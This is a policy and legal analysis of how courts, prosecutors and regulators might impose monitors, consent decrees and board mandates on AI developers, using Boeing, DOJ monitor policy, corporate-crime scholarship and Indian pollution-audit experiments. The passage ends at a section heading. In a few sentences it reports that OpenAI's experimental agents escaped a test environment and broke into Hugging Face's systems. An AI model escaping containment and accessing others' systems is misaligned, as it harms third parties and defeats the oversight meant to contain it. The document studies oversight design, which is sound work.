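# Outside monitors, court orders and board changes imposed on AI developers after safety violations

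## What the measures are, who can impose them, and which decisions they must reach

When a company breaks the law in a way that endangers people, the usual penalty is a fine. Courts, regulators and prosecutors can also change how the company works by appointing an outside monitor to check on it, imposing requirements that a judge will enforce, or making it change its board. Banks, carmakers and technology companies have all been subject to such measures, but the companies that build the most capable AI models have little experience of them. As of early December 2026, no court is known to have placed an outside monitor over how such a developer trains or releases its models.

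In 2026, state attorneys general asked courts for orders against OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, after its experimental agents broke out of a test and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. It is unclear whether measures imposed from outside can change a developer's choices about dangerous models, or how they affect employees who neither took part in the violation nor supervised it.

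An order here means any binding instrument that requires a company to change its conduct or governance, whether it comes from a judge, an agency or a settlement with prosecutors. A monitor is an independent outsider, usually paid by the company, who checks whether the company obeys an order and reports to the authority behind it. In a memorandum on civil settlements, the U.S. Department of Justice counted anyone with that job as a monitor, even if the settlement used the word "trustee" or "auditor". A consent decree is a settlement that a court enters as its own order, so a judge can punish a breach as contempt of court. A board mandate is a requirement in an order or settlement to change a board's members, committees or powers. One settlement can contain all of these.

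### Ordered, negotiated, volunteered

Companies differ widely in how much choice they have about accepting these measures. They have the least when a judge issues an injunction or a regulator issues a decision, because they can only obey or appeal. If a judge appoints a monitor in such a case, the judge also controls the procedure, which is why the U.S. Department of Justice's *Monitor Selection Policy* excludes court-appointed monitors.

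Far more often, the company negotiates under legal pressure and signs a consent decree, a guilty plea or a deferred prosecution agreement, in which prosecutors file charges but suspend them while the company meets set conditions. The company accepts the terms because a trial looks worse, but it also bargains over them, so companies under investigation often have a say in who monitors them and what the monitor may look at.

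At the other end are voluntary arrangements, such as embedded assessors, who are outside researchers working inside an AI developer under an agreement with it. No order requires the developer to give them access, and the developer can in principle withdraw it.

A negotiated decree binds a company as firmly as a judgment after trial, and even a voluntary promise can become enforceable. Zweifel-Keegan argues in *A view from DC* that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer-protection agency, can hold developers to public commitments such as the White House Accord of September 2026. The FTC would presumably allege deception, since a company that breaks a public safety promise may have misled its customers.

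### A monitorship from selection to termination

Boeing's July 2024 plea agreement shows how prosecutors and a large company write terms for an outside monitor, and it is a useful example because the case involved physical danger. Boeing agreed to plead guilty to conspiring to defraud the United States by deceiving the aviation officials who evaluated its 737 MAX, a model involved in two crashes. A federal judge rejected the deal that December, partly because of its monitor provisions, so no monitor ever worked under it.

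*Memorandum on Selection of Monitors in Criminal Division Matters* (Galeotti, 2025), issued by the head of the Justice Department's Criminal Division, sets out how monitors are chosen. Within 20 business days of signing its agreement with prosecutors, the company proposes three to five candidates and says which it prefers. Each candidate certifies that he or she has not worked for the company in the past two years and has no interest in it. The company certifies that it will not employ the monitor for at least two years afterward. Prosecutors interview the candidates and recommend one, a standing committee of four officials votes, the head of the division reviews the result, and the Deputy Attorney General's office must approve it. The parties aim to finish within 60 business days.

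No judge takes part in choosing the monitor. Boeing's agreement also gave the company some say, and the Washington Legal Foundation (2024) noted that families of the crash victims wanted the judge to choose.

The mandate sets what the monitor may examine, and in a safety case it can exclude safety decisions entirely. *The DOJ mandates on Boeing look to designed for FRAUD not SAFETY*, by the consultancy JDA Solutions, reproduces the clause that did so for Boeing, which said the monitor's work would not include "substantive review of the Company's design, engineering, or manufacturing processes and decisions". The parties excluded these decisions because the Federal Aviation Administration already supervised them, and nobody wanted two supervisors giving different instructions. The United States has no equivalent agency that approves AI developers' designs, so the same clause in an AI settlement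 would leave nobody supervising the engineering.

The monitor then writes a work plan. Under Galeotti's rules, the plan comes with a budget for the whole job, including the team's size and expected hours. Prosecutors cap the hourly rates and approve a new cost estimate before each phase. The company, the monitor and the government must all meet at least twice a year.

Monitors usually have broad access to documents and staff, but only within their mandate. Boeing would have had to give its monitor access to all the information, records, facilities and employees the monitor needed (Insurance Journal, 2024), but only to judge whether Boeing's controls, record-keeping and policies complied with fraud law. The monitor might have interviewed an engineer about how the company documented a decision without asking whether the decision was sound.

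After reviewing the company, the monitor reports to it and to the government and recommends changes. *Compliance Monitors* (2021), by the law firm Gibson Dunn, gives an example schedule in which the first report arrives 180 days after the start. The company then has 60 days to object that a recommendation is impractical and another 60 to consider adopting the rest. The second review begins about 185 days after that, roughly ten months after the first report, and lasts 60 days. A developer that releases models every few months would make several release decisions between the first report and the second review, and an unknown number of smaller decisions.

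U.S. Justice Department agreements commonly let a company that refuses a monitor's recommendation propose another way to reach the same goal, with prosecutors settling any dispute. For Boeing, the department made hiring the monitor a condition of three years' probation but kept supervision of the monitor for itself. Following the monitor's advice was not a condition, so the judge could not have acted on a refusal, and Boeing and the prosecutors would have had to resolve it between themselves.

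In the later reports, the monitor certifies whether the company's compliance program is reasonably designed to prevent and detect a repeat of the violation. When the agreement ends, company leaders sign their own certification under penalty of law.

The monitorship ends when its term runs out or when prosecutors decide to end it early. The Justice Department released the commodities trader Glencore from its monitorship in 2025, citing its "sole discretion" under the plea agreement, according to Secretariat's *Navigating New Rules of the Road*. In September of that year, prosecutors were also discussing whether to drop the monitor of the cryptocurrency exchange Binance, according to Bloomberg Law's *Binance Nears Deal to Escape Compliance Monitor Imposed by DOJ* (2025). Anyone relying on a three-year monitorship of an AI developer should therefore ask who can end it early.

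### When prosecutors ask for a monitor at all

Galeotti's memorandum also narrowed the cases in which the Criminal Division imposes a monitor. Prosecutors must weigh the risk that the company will repeat a crime that significantly affects US interests, such as one that threatens national security, and whether another government body already supervises the company well enough. They must also judge the company's compliance program and culture as of the settlement date, so improvements made after the violation count in its favor, and consider whether it has tested its new controls and can keep testing them itself. A monitor must never serve as punishment, and the expected benefit must outweigh the cost and the interference with the business.

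For an AI developer, some of these factors favor a monitor and others weigh against one. The absence of a dedicated safety regulator is a reason to impose a monitor, and so would be a violation with national-security consequences. But a developer with money and good engineers can rebuild its safeguards in the months before it settles, and prosecutors must then give it credit for doing so. It would still be unclear whether anyone had tested the new safeguards for long enough. Developers change their models faster than most companies change their products, so a control's success on an earlier model is weak evidence that it will work on the current one.

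Galeotti tells prosecutors that a company has less need of a monitor if it takes appropriate action against the people involved in the misconduct and their supervisors. That gives managers a reason to discipline individuals before a settlement. The incentive appears to spare uninvolved employees, provided the company identifies the right people.

The policy tightened again in March 2026. Under a department-wide rule, prosecutors no longer require a monitor for a company that reports its own misconduct and fully cooperates, according to the law firm Debevoise's *DOJ Announces Department-Wide Corporate Enforcement Policy* (2026). This gives an AI developer that finds a violation first a clear way to avoid a federal criminal monitor, though one that hears about it from the victim may struggle to qualify.

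### How a consent decree binds, changes and ends

A judge enforces a consent decree, a role that prosecutors have under a plea or deferred prosecution agreement. If the authority believes the company has broken the decree, it asks the court to hold the company in contempt. The judge can then impose fines that grow daily until the company complies, order compensation, or add stricter terms. Under a deferred prosecution agreement, prosecutors can instead revive the suspended charges, and the agreement usually lets them decide whether a breach occurred.

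Federal judges must write injunctions in specific terms and describe in reasonable detail the acts they require or forbid, and they will not hold a company in contempt for breaking a rule that has two fair readings. An order to "develop models safely" would be too vague to enforce, but a court could probably enforce "Do not resume a run after an escape from the test environment until the head of security has signed a written review." Much of the difficulty in writing a decree for an AI developer is making it that specific without requiring a procedure that next year's systems make pointless.

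In *Rufo v. Inmates of Suffolk County Jail* (1992), the US Supreme Court held that a party asking a court to modify a decree must show a significant change in facts or law and propose a revision suited to it. Both AI developers and the authorities on the other side could often show such a change. A decree ends on the date written into it, or earlier if the judge finds that the company has complied in good faith and the decree has served its purpose.

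Lawyers call many FTC orders "consent orders", but the commission issues them, not a court. It goes to court for civil penalties if a company disobeys, and it can reopen its own orders. In December 2025 it set aside an order against Rytr, a company whose AI writing tool could generate fake customer reviews. Rytr had agreed to stop offering that service. Holland & Knight, a law firm, traces the reversal to a July 2025 White House plan that directed the FTC to review its existing orders and seek to change or drop any that unduly burdened AI innovation. The agency's leadership had changed, and the new leaders concluded that the original complaint described no violation. Nothing in the firm's account suggests that they released Rytr because it had reformed.

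### Legal routes to an AI developer

An authority needs a legal claim before it can demand any of these measures, and the claim tends to shape the remedy. For example, Boeing's monitor would have looked for fraud because that was the company's crime.

State law offers the most open-ended route. California's unfair-competition statute covers unlawful, unfair and fraudulent business practices, and it lets a judge issue any orders necessary to prevent them, including appointing a receiver, an outsider who takes charge of property or a business. Public nuisance law lets a state ask a court to end conduct that endangers a community. California used both against OpenAI in November 2026, in the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*. Florida, which had sued in June, went further by asking a court to stop OpenAI from developing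 new models without independent safety guardrails (Stan, 2026, *Stop calling it safe*). The weakness of using state law this way is that it is new. A judge would have to decide that public nuisance, an old doctrine about polluted streams and blocked roads, covers software testing, and then write instructions for a technical process that few judges know.

State supervision of charities gives states more influence over governance, but it applies to few companies. OpenAI began as a nonprofit, and its founding articles dedicate its assets irrevocably to a charitable purpose. California's attorney general has a duty to protect such assets and relied on it when he questioned OpenAI's plan to restructure, according to KPBS's *California is investigating OpenAI's conversion to a for-profit company* (2025). He later cleared the restructuring under a binding agreement whose terms include an internal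 committee that reviews each model's safety and security, according to Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), which cites POLITICO. The state can use this authority without a prior violation, but only because OpenAI has a charity behind it, and states have no similar authority over a developer founded as an ordinary company.

At the federal level, the FTC can act against unfair or deceptive practices. Zweifel-Keegan reports that the agency has opened an investigation into OpenAI, its competitor Anthropic, and METR, an organization that evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities. Holland & Knight says the agency now prefers deception cases, in which a company said something false about its product. An order in such a case would most naturally govern what a developer tells the public about its safeguards. It could indirectly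 improve a training decision if the developer chose to make its claims true, but the developer could comply more easily by no longer making them.

Criminal settlements have produced the most elaborate monitorships, but for now they are among the least likely ways for an AI developer to get a monitor. They can also change who runs a company. The IRS's *Binance and CEO plead guilty to federal charges in $4 billion resolution* (2023) records that Binance's founder pleaded guilty alongside his company and resigned as chief executive. With an AI developer, prosecutors would have trouble identifying a crime. The main US hacking statute applies to someone who intentionally accesses a computer without permission, and Zweifel-Keegan recounts that the law professor Paul Ohm told a Senate subcommittee that it fits autonomous agents poorly. If no employee meant the agents to break in, prosecutors might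 have no one whose intent they could prove. False statements to officials or investors would be easier to prosecute, but the monitor would then have a mandate to look for fraud, which was the problem at Boeing.

*Article 93* of the EU AI Act gives the European Commission powers specifically over general-purpose AI models. The Commission may ask a provider to comply with its legal duties, to reduce a systemic risk that an official evaluation has found to be serious, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Before the Commission makes a request, its AI Office may open a structured dialogue with the provider. If the provider of a model with systemic risk offers commitments during that dialogue, the Commission can make them binding by decision and declare that it sees no further grounds for action.

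The article does not mention monitors or boards. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* compares the procedure to the one in EU competition law, where companies offer to change their behavior to close a case. In competition cases, the Commission often has the company pay a trustee to check that it keeps its promises, as it did with Amazon in 2022. A provider could plausibly offer the same for an AI model, but it would choose its offer with the aim of ending the proceeding.

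### Four decisions, and what it takes to change them

A safety decision is a choice to start, continue, pause, deploy internally or release an AI model in view of its risks. Four of these decisions matter most here, and different people usually make them.

The decision to start a training run is largely about computing power. The chief executive and the heads of research make it when they allocate chips and money. The model does not exist yet, so nobody can test it for danger, and the only evidence is forecasts and experience with earlier models.

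Much more junior staff decide whether to continue a run after a warning. A research lead or an engineer on duty sees an odd log entry or a security alert and has to judge, perhaps within hours, whether to halt an expensive run. Continuing may not require anyone's sign-off. California's complaint alleges that OpenAI ignored or missed signs of escaped agents for weeks, which would put this decision near the center of the Hugging Face affair.

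Internal deployment begins when a developer's staff or automated agents start using a model that is not available to the public. Research and security managers typically approve it. Outsiders may not learn of it, even though a model with access to the company's code and computers can do harm.

The decision to release a model publicly has the most formal procedure. Under the 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on severe risks, an internal advisory group makes a recommendation and senior leaders decide. The board's Safety and Security Committee can delay or stop the release on safety grounds. Under Anthropic's scaling policy in force that year, the chief executive and a designated safety officer made the final decision.

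A measure restructures one of these decisions only if it changes who makes it, what evidence they use, or what power they have to stop the work. But a company can satisfy an order by writing policies, training staff and filing reports while the same people keep making the same choices from the same information. This is cosmetic compliance, and a monitor who reads only policies and reports will have trouble detecting it.

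Boeing's agreement would have left all three unchanged for engineering decisions. A veto gives a board committee the power to stop a release, but the committee may never hear about an alert during training. If a court granted Florida's request and could define what counts as an independent guardrail, the order would reach the decision to start development. The choice to continue after a warning is the hardest to reach from outside, because it is quick and technical and often leaves no record. A monitor who arrives ten months later can learn only what somebody wrote down, so an order covering that choice would have to specify which alerts stop a run automatically and who may restart it.

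## The theory of when an outside order works better than a fine

Economists who study punishment usually start from a condition that Gary Becker set out in 1968. A company complies with a rule when P × F is greater than B, where P is the probability that authorities catch and punish a violation, F is the penalty and B is what the company expects to gain by breaking the rule. An authority that catches one violation in ten therefore has to set the penalty at more than ten times the gain.

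In principle, a large enough fine would make a company's owners want compliance, and the managers, who know the business better than any judge, would find the cheapest way to achieve it without outside supervision. Monitors and board mandates cost money and slow decisions, so they need some further justification.

A company affects the chance that its own violations are detected. Suppose the penalty is $200 million and the chance of detection is 10%, so the expected penalty is $20 million. If the company gets better at finding and reporting its violations, and the chance of detection rises to 40%, the expected penalty for any violation that still happens rises to $80 million. A company facing a fixed fine may therefore prefer not to look for violations.

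Arlen and Kahan (2017), in *Corporate Governance Regulation through Nonprosecution*, would solve this by charging much lower penalties to companies that do well at "policing", their term for everything a company does to detect, investigate and report wrongdoing by its own people. In the example, the penalty for such a company would have to fall below $50 million to leave it no worse off for having looked. They argue that, with the right discount, fines and general rules work better than orders written for one company after the wrongdoing, with one main exception.

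### When the manager gains and the company loses

The exception is a company whose senior managers or directors benefit personally from weak policing that harms the company. Arlen and Kahan call this problem "policing agency costs". Their example is executives who are about to retire, or whom investors will soon push out unless results improve. The executives' bonuses depend on revenue this year and next, and the company is expanding into a region where bribes win contracts. Weak controls will raise sales now, and any fine will arrive after the executives have left. Younger executives with pay linked to long-run results might resist a takeover to save their jobs, but they would have little reason to tolerate bribery.

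A fine can fail to deter a violation when the manager who makes the decision bears little of the penalty. In a hypothetical case, a violation would earn the company $15 million but carry a 10% chance of a $200 million penalty. The expected penalty is $20 million, so the company would lose $5 million on average and should comply. But the manager will receive a $1 million bonus if the project goes ahead, and she bears only 1% of any penalty, through lower pay later on. Her share of the expected penalty is $200,000, so she gains $800,000 on average by violating.

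A bigger fine could stop her, but it would have to exceed $1 billion. Other people would pay 99% of it, and most of them already had reason to want compliance.

A monitor can change her calculation more cheaply. Suppose the monitor raises the chance of detection to 40%. Her expected share of the penalty rises to $800,000, which is still less than the bonus. Now suppose the order also makes her personally responsible for a specific safeguard, so that the company would dismiss her for breaching it, which would cost her $3 million. She would then lose $5 million if caught, an expected loss of $2 million, so she complies. Without the monitor, the threat of dismissal would not have been enough, because at 10% detection her expected loss would be only $500,000.

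In this case, shareholders and the directors who answer to them are better off if the monitor succeeds, so they have reason to support him as long as he costs less than the $5 million that preventing the violation saves the company on average. If he costs more, imposing him has to be justified by the harm the violation would do to people outside the company.

If the violation would earn the company $50 million, the company comes out $30 million ahead by violating, and the monitor loses his allies. He could still deter the violation by raising detection to 40%, which would bring the expected penalty to $80 million. But violating is profitable as long as detection stays below 25%, so the company has a reason to keep him from raising it that far. It can bargain for a narrow mandate, propose candidates who are unlikely to dig, and answer his questions slowly and literally. Once he leaves and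 detection falls back to 10%, violating is profitable again. A penalty above $500 million would remove the incentive even at 10% detection, and Arlen and Kahan recommend that kind of increase when existing fines are too low.

An AI developer could fit either case. A research manager whose promotion depends on finishing a training run on schedule resembles the manager in the first case. A developer that expects to win a market by releasing first is more like the company in the second case, and its expected gain may be so large and uncertain that nobody can say what fine would outweigh it.

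### Why not punish the manager, or regulate everyone?

Arlen and Kahan think individual penalties are essential against people who knowingly commit crimes, but they see problems with punishing everyone responsible for weak policing instead of sending in a monitor. Responsibility for a control often runs from a local compliance officer through the finance chief to the board, so authorities may struggle to find one person to blame. Executives who fear personal liability under a vague standard will also overspend on compliance, because they are protecting themselves with the company's money. The responsible person may also live abroad or be unable to pay.

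General regulation has the advantage of covering companies that nobody has caught yet. But a regulator can't easily tell from outside which companies have managers who profit from weak policing, and a rule strict enough for those companies would burden all the others. Prosecutors learn this while investigating a violation. They may find that a chief executive weakened a program to protect his freedom of action, or that managers quietly let an inquiry lapse because the misconduct was helping them reach a bonus target.

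It follows that an order should do something about the managers' incentives. Arlen and Kahan favor specific duties that somebody can verify, assigned to people who know they will take the blame for a breach. They also favor moving oversight to people who don't share the managers' interest, such as outside directors or a monitor. They see little value in a general instruction to adopt an effective compliance program. Yet of the 185 deferred prosecution and nonprosecution agreements they counted from 2008 to 2014, 82% required a compliance program and only 31% a monitor. (In a nonprosecution agreement, prosecutors file no charges at all.)

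Arlen and Kahan also list companies that probably don't need an order. A controlling shareholder usually has both the power and the motive to make managers comply, so a fine should be enough. Managers who promptly reported a violation and cooperated were probably not profiting from ignorance. A change of ownership or leadership may also have removed the problem. Arlen and Kahan doubt the terms that prosecutors imposed after an explosion at a Massey Energy coal mine, because by then another company had bought Massey and its chief executive had left.

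Arlen and Kahan's theory only partly fits AI safety. It mainly concerns people who know they are breaking the law, and it expressly excludes oversight failures in which responsibility is diffuse and nobody chose to violate the law for personal benefit. An escape by AI agents could well be that kind of failure. If engineers misread an alert because they didn't understand it, an order aimed at managers' incentives might not address the cause. Arlen and Kahan would respond to honest mistakes with clearer general standards or, in some cases, leave them alone.

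A second difficulty is that a developer might cause more harm than it could pay for. Suppose good safeguards cost $10 million, and a company that skips them has a 1% chance of causing harm that leads to a penalty. The penalty would have to exceed $1 billion to make the safeguards worth buying, and a smaller company could go bankrupt rather than pay it. If inspectors can instead punish missing safeguards before any harm occurs, and they catch 25% of the companies without them, a penalty just above $40 million is enough.

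That is a strong argument for enforcing safeguards directly, but Arlen and Kahan think it supports general regulation, because an order reaches only a company that has already been caught. They would also advise prosecutors against filling gaps in the law one company at a time, since legislators may have had good reasons to leave them. This advice is harder to accept for frontier AI in the United States, where no agency approves designs and the gaps may exist only because the legislature is slow. Still, an order against one developer would leave its competitors free to skip the same safeguard.

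### Prosecutors as reformers

Prosecutors took up these remedies to solve a practical problem, not because of a theory of managers' incentives. As Garrett (2007) describes in *Structural Reform Prosecution*, a criminal charge could destroy a large company along with the jobs and savings of people who had done nothing wrong, so prosecutors rarely wanted to bring one. Instead, they used the threat of indictment to obtain internal reforms, though Garrett's companion essay, *United States v. Goliath*, describes it as a threat they could hardly risk carrying out.

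Garrett compares this with the American civil rights cases of the 1960s and 1970s, in which judges supervised the reform of schools, prisons and mental hospitals. The corporate version grew quickly after the accounting scandals of the early 2000s. Before 2003, prosecutors had never reported more than two such agreements in a year. They signed four that year, then eight, ten and thirteen in the next three years. The accounting firm KPMG agreed in 2005 to close its private tax practice and accept a former chairman of the Securities and Exchange Commission as its monitor for three years.

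Garrett finds that prosecutors mostly pursued their stated goal of better compliance, but some terms had little to do with the crime. The New York Racing Association had to install slot machines because the state hoped to use the revenue for its schools. MCI, a telecommunications company, promised state prosecutors in Oklahoma that it would create 1,600 jobs there, and later paid a fine for failing to.

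Terms like these give some support to the complaint that prosecutors lack the expertise to redesign companies. Garrett quotes John Coffee, a scholar of corporate law, as saying, "I don't think prosecutors are particularly skilled in corporate governance." Arlen and Kahan add that prosecutors see the benefits of preventing crime more clearly than the costs of compliance. But they reply that a prosecutor who has just investigated a company knows why its policing failed and can design a remedy for that failure. Garrett notes that prosecutors also work with specialist agencies while a company carries out its agreement.

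For an AI developer, the reply is only half convincing. An investigation could establish that a manager ignored a warning because she would have lost a promotion by stopping the run. Prosecutors would not learn from it how to build a test environment that a capable agent can't escape, and they may have no specialist agency to ask. They could reasonably decide who must have the power to stop a run, then leave the technical design to engineers and have a qualified monitor test the result.

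Another objection is that prosecutors write these terms with hardly any supervision. Arlen (2016) argues in *Prosecuting Beyond the Rule of Law* that one prosecutor's office can create new duties for a company under threat of criminal punishment, with few limits in advance and little judicial review afterward. Nonprosecution agreements never reach a judge. Deferred prosecution agreements do, but the Justice Department maintains that judges can't reject or rewrite particular mandates in them, and a federal appeals court largely agreed in 2016.

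*Institutional Competence and Organizational Prosecutions* (Richman, 2007), a response to Garrett, defends deferred prosecution agreements by arguing that without them prosecutors would get substantially less cooperation from companies and their employees. But Arlen's objection is about who supervises the terms, and prosecutors can get similar reforms with more court supervision. Garrett points to plea agreements, probation and civil consent decrees. The judge who rejected Boeing's plea deal probably could not have rejected a deferred prosecution agreement. The state lawsuits against OpenAI also go through courts, so Arlen's criticism applies less to them, although a judge may know no more about AI training than a prosecutor does.

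### Companies that comply on paper

The most serious objection for AI safety is that compliance may be cosmetic. Enron had a compliance program named "Respect, Integrity, Communication and Excellence", which Garrett says existed only on paper.

*Cosmetic Compliance and the Failure of Negotiated Governance* (Krawiec, 2003) explains why such programs survive. American law reduces penalties for companies with "effective" compliance programs, but judges and regulators can't easily tell whether a program is effective. They can see a code of conduct, a training course and a compliance office, all of which a company can set up without reducing misconduct. The company then gets a smaller penalty and a better reputation. Honest companies may also adopt costly procedures they don't need, because they fear harsh treatment if something goes wrong and they don't have them.

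Krawiec says a company may choose a program that doesn't work because the violation is profitable for the company, or because it is profitable for the managers at the company's expense. These are the $50 million and $15 million cases. A monitor has a much better chance in the second, because somebody powerful inside the company wants the program to work. Krawiec thinks most managers sincerely want to prevent violations, but she objects that the law rewards programs without good evidence that the programs prevent them.

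Arlen and Kahan accept that compliance programs existing only on paper are a problem, but reply that authorities can spot them more easily after a violation. How well a program works depends on qualities such as the attention and courage of the compliance staff, which are hard to judge until the staff have faced a real case. Compliance with specific duties is also harder to fake than compliance with general ones.

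Their reply applies better to the failed program than to its replacement, because safeguards rebuilt just before a settlement usually haven't faced a real emergency yet. A specific duty can also become a formality, as when the head of security has to sign a review before a run resumes and signs it without reading it. A monitor would learn more by staging an escape and seeing whether the run stops than by collecting signatures. The monitor also needs a reason to report bad news about the company that pays him, a problem that experiments with auditors have examined.

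### What independent directors can see

An order can also give more power to independent directors, board members who don't work for the company. In the worked example, a director without a bonus that depends on the project would side with the shareholders. Arlen and Kahan expect such directors to carry out clear instructions, such as giving the head of compliance a direct line to the board. The directors would gain nothing by refusing, and shareholders could sue them if they deliberately ignored the duty.

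Independent directors are much less useful when they have to find out for themselves what is going on. They often lack the time and detailed knowledge for close supervision, and they usually depend on management for their information. The chief executive can decide which test results go into the board papers and how much time the board gets to discuss them. Even if nobody lies, a summary that calls an alert "resolved" may be enough to keep directors from asking about it.

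Suppose one model in ten has a serious safety flaw, the staff always notice it, and managers pass on half of the warnings. A board committee that hears no warning should still put the chance of a flaw at about 5%. If managers pass on none, the chance remains 10%. If staff can reach the committee directly and 90% of the warnings get through, hearing no warning lowers the chance to about 1%. The committee has the same power to block a release in all three cases, but the absence of warnings provides much reassurance only in the third.

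A board mandate therefore has to change what directors know as well as who they are. Bristol-Myers Squibb, a drug company accused of misleading investors, accepted an agreement that did some of both. It added an outside director whom prosecutors approved and separated the jobs of chairman and chief executive. The chairman also had to attend the meetings where managers prepared for calls with financial analysts, so he could hear the discussion before anyone summarized it. Arlen and Kahan doubt that separating the two jobs does much by itself, but they would support it if the chairman also took responsibility for policing. At an AI developer, the equivalent might be a committee that receives raw alerts, questions engineers without their managers present, and pays for its own tests. Directors who meet once a month would still be too slow to decide whether a run in progress should continue.

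### Predictions that evidence can test

If Arlen and Kahan are right, monitors are likely to achieve most at companies where managers profited at the shareholders' expense. A company that itself profited would likely resist the monitor and return to misconduct after the monitor leaves, unless penalties have risen. Orders would likely add little at companies that reported themselves promptly or have since replaced the people responsible. A study that simply compares companies with and without monitors could easily mislead, because prosecutors tend to send monitors to the worst offenders.

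Assigning specific duties to a named person should change behavior more than a general instruction to improve compliance. If Krawiec is right, the things a company can easily display, such as policies and completed training, should improve much faster than its record of violations. Observing behavior directly should reveal problems that document reviews miss, especially when the company doesn't control the observer's pay or next job.

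New directors should make little difference if they receive the same reports as the old ones, but if they have their own sources of information, they should sometimes delay or stop a project that management wanted to continue. A committee that has never done so may have overseen good managers, or it may not have heard about the problems, and an observer can't tell which from its voting record alone.

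## Experiments and statistical studies of outside checks

Researchers have studied outside checks on factories, savings banks and police departments, where they could often measure the harm themselves instead of relying on the organization's own account. None of these organizations builds AI models, but the studies can test some of the theory's predictions, especially that a checker who depends on a company for money will go easy on it.

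### Who chooses and pays the auditor

In 1996 the high court of Gujarat, a state in western India, began requiring its more heavily polluting plants to submit an outside audit every year. Each plant hired and paid its own auditor, who measured its emissions in three different seasons and reported to the state's pollution regulator. The rules limited an audit firm to three consecutive years at the same plant and allowed the regulator to decertify firms that filed inaccurate reports. But plants were paying about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, while a proper one at a textile plant, the most common type in the area, cost around 40,000. So many auditors were probably not taking all the measurements.

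*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year experiment, run with the regulator, covering 473 plants. About half of the plants, chosen at random, came under new rules. The researchers assigned each of these plants an auditor by lottery, who received a flat 45,000 rupees from a central fund whatever the report showed. Engineers from independent colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, pay also depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the engineers'. The more accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

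Near the end of the experiment, the engineers also repeated readings at plants that still hired their own auditors. Those auditors had reported 93% of the plants as meeting the limit for suspended particles, a form of air pollution, but 59% of the engineers' readings were above it. Nearly three-quarters of the auditors' readings were between 75% and 100% of the limit, compared with 19% of the engineers' readings. Across all pollutants, 29% of the audit readings falsely showed that a plant was complying with the law.

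The new rules cut false reports of compliance by about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules at the same time, and these firms reported higher pollution at the plants under the new rules, so the improvement did not come simply from the experiment attracting more honest auditors.

About six months after the last audits, the researchers measured pollution at plants in both groups. It was 0.21 standard deviations lower under the new rules. For a common measure of water pollution, that is about 43 milligrams per liter. The average reading was 191 and the legal limit was 30, so a plant could make a large cut and still break the law. The share of readings within the limit rose by less than three percentage points from 57%, which could have been chance.

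Almost all of the improvement came from the dirtiest plants, probably because they had the most to fear from an honest audit. The regulator threatened closure or cut off a plant's utilities in more than 70% of cases when a reading was above ten times the limit, but in under 10% when it was less than 1.5 times the limit. A monitor's honest report is likewise likely to change what a company does only if the company expects somebody to act on it.

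The size of the improvement is less certain than the change in the auditors' reports. Several plants under the old rules had extremely high readings, and when the researchers capped the top 1% of readings, the estimated reduction fell from 0.21 to 0.11 standard deviations. The researchers had reason to think the high readings were real, since those plants had long records of violations. They followed the plants for only two years and warn that the engineers might eventually have started colluding with the auditors.

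The experiment can't show which of the new rules mattered most, because the plants got all of them together. The accuracy bonus may have helped, since reported pollution at plants under the new rules had been falling and then jumped by about a quarter of a standard deviation as soon as the bonus began. But every auditor working under the new rules became eligible at the same time, so the researchers had no randomly chosen group without the bonus for comparison.

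Duflo and colleagues argue that each rule's effect depends on the others. An auditor who earns more but faces no checks can keep the extra money and go on inventing readings. If the plant still chooses the auditor, repeat readings give only a weak incentive to report accurately, because a reputation for leniency still brings in work.

A corporate monitor is in a better position than an auditor under Gujarat's old system. The company still proposes the candidates and pays the monitor, but prosecutors must approve the choice, so it can't just hire someone else if it dislikes the first report. The conflict of interest may instead come from wanting future work, because a lawyer who hopes to be a monitor again needs another company to propose her. Companies might be less likely to propose a monitor known for being thorough, even if prosecutors might be more likely to approve her.

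The repeat readings would be harder to use with AI developers, because two capable engineers may honestly disagree about whether a test environment is secure, whereas two teams measuring the same chimney ten days apart can expect similar numbers. A second team could check a monitor's work more easily when a test has a clear result, such as whether a training run stopped after an alarm.

Cost was a smaller obstacle to the reform. Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimated the cost at $1,300 per plant, including the plants' spending on pollution equipment, and the benefit of cleaner air and water at $7,300, though they stress that these figures rest on strong assumptions. Still, in every market they knew of, the audited organization hired its own auditor.

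### More inspections, little improvement

In an experiment that ran alongside the audit reform, the same team doubled the rate of government inspections at some plants and had the regulator assign the extra visits at random. Compliance improved only slightly (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2018, *The Value of Regulatory Discretion*).

In a 2014 version of the study, Duflo and colleagues found that plants in the program were more than twice as likely as the others to be inspected and cited for breaking pollution standards. But the regulator was no more likely to find extreme polluters (plants that emitted five times the legal limit), which inspection and citation counts alone would not have shown.

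The problem seems to have been where the extra inspectors went. Before the experiment, the regulator already focused on the plants it suspected most. Half of all plants got less than one inspection a year, while those it expected to pollute most might get ten. Using a model based on the experiment, Duflo and colleagues estimated that inspections of plants the regulator chose reduced pollution three times as much as the same number of inspections of plants chosen at random.

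Suppose 5 out of 100 plants are extreme polluters, and inspectors already visit those five often. If the regulator adds 100 random visits, about 95 will go to plants that are clean or whose violations are too small to bring a serious penalty. Duflo and colleagues estimated that an average inspection in the program cost a plant about half as much as an ordinary inspection, because it was less likely to reach an extreme polluter.

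The regulator already punished extreme violations, and the audit reform did better because it made auditors less likely to hide them. Neither reform brought many more plants within the legal limit, but under the audit reform the worst plants polluted less.

Random selection kept the auditors honest, since they couldn't predict which readings the engineers would repeat, but it was a poor way to find the dirtiest plants. A monitor at an AI developer would likewise learn more by concentrating on the most dangerous training runs than by dividing his time evenly, as long as he could tell which runs those were. In Gujarat, even the regulator's own information about pollution was poor, and the researchers concluded that better measurement would have reduced emissions further. A new monitor may know less than that regulator did, and he would have to rely partly on the company to tell him where to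 look.

### What savings banks did when their supervisors quit

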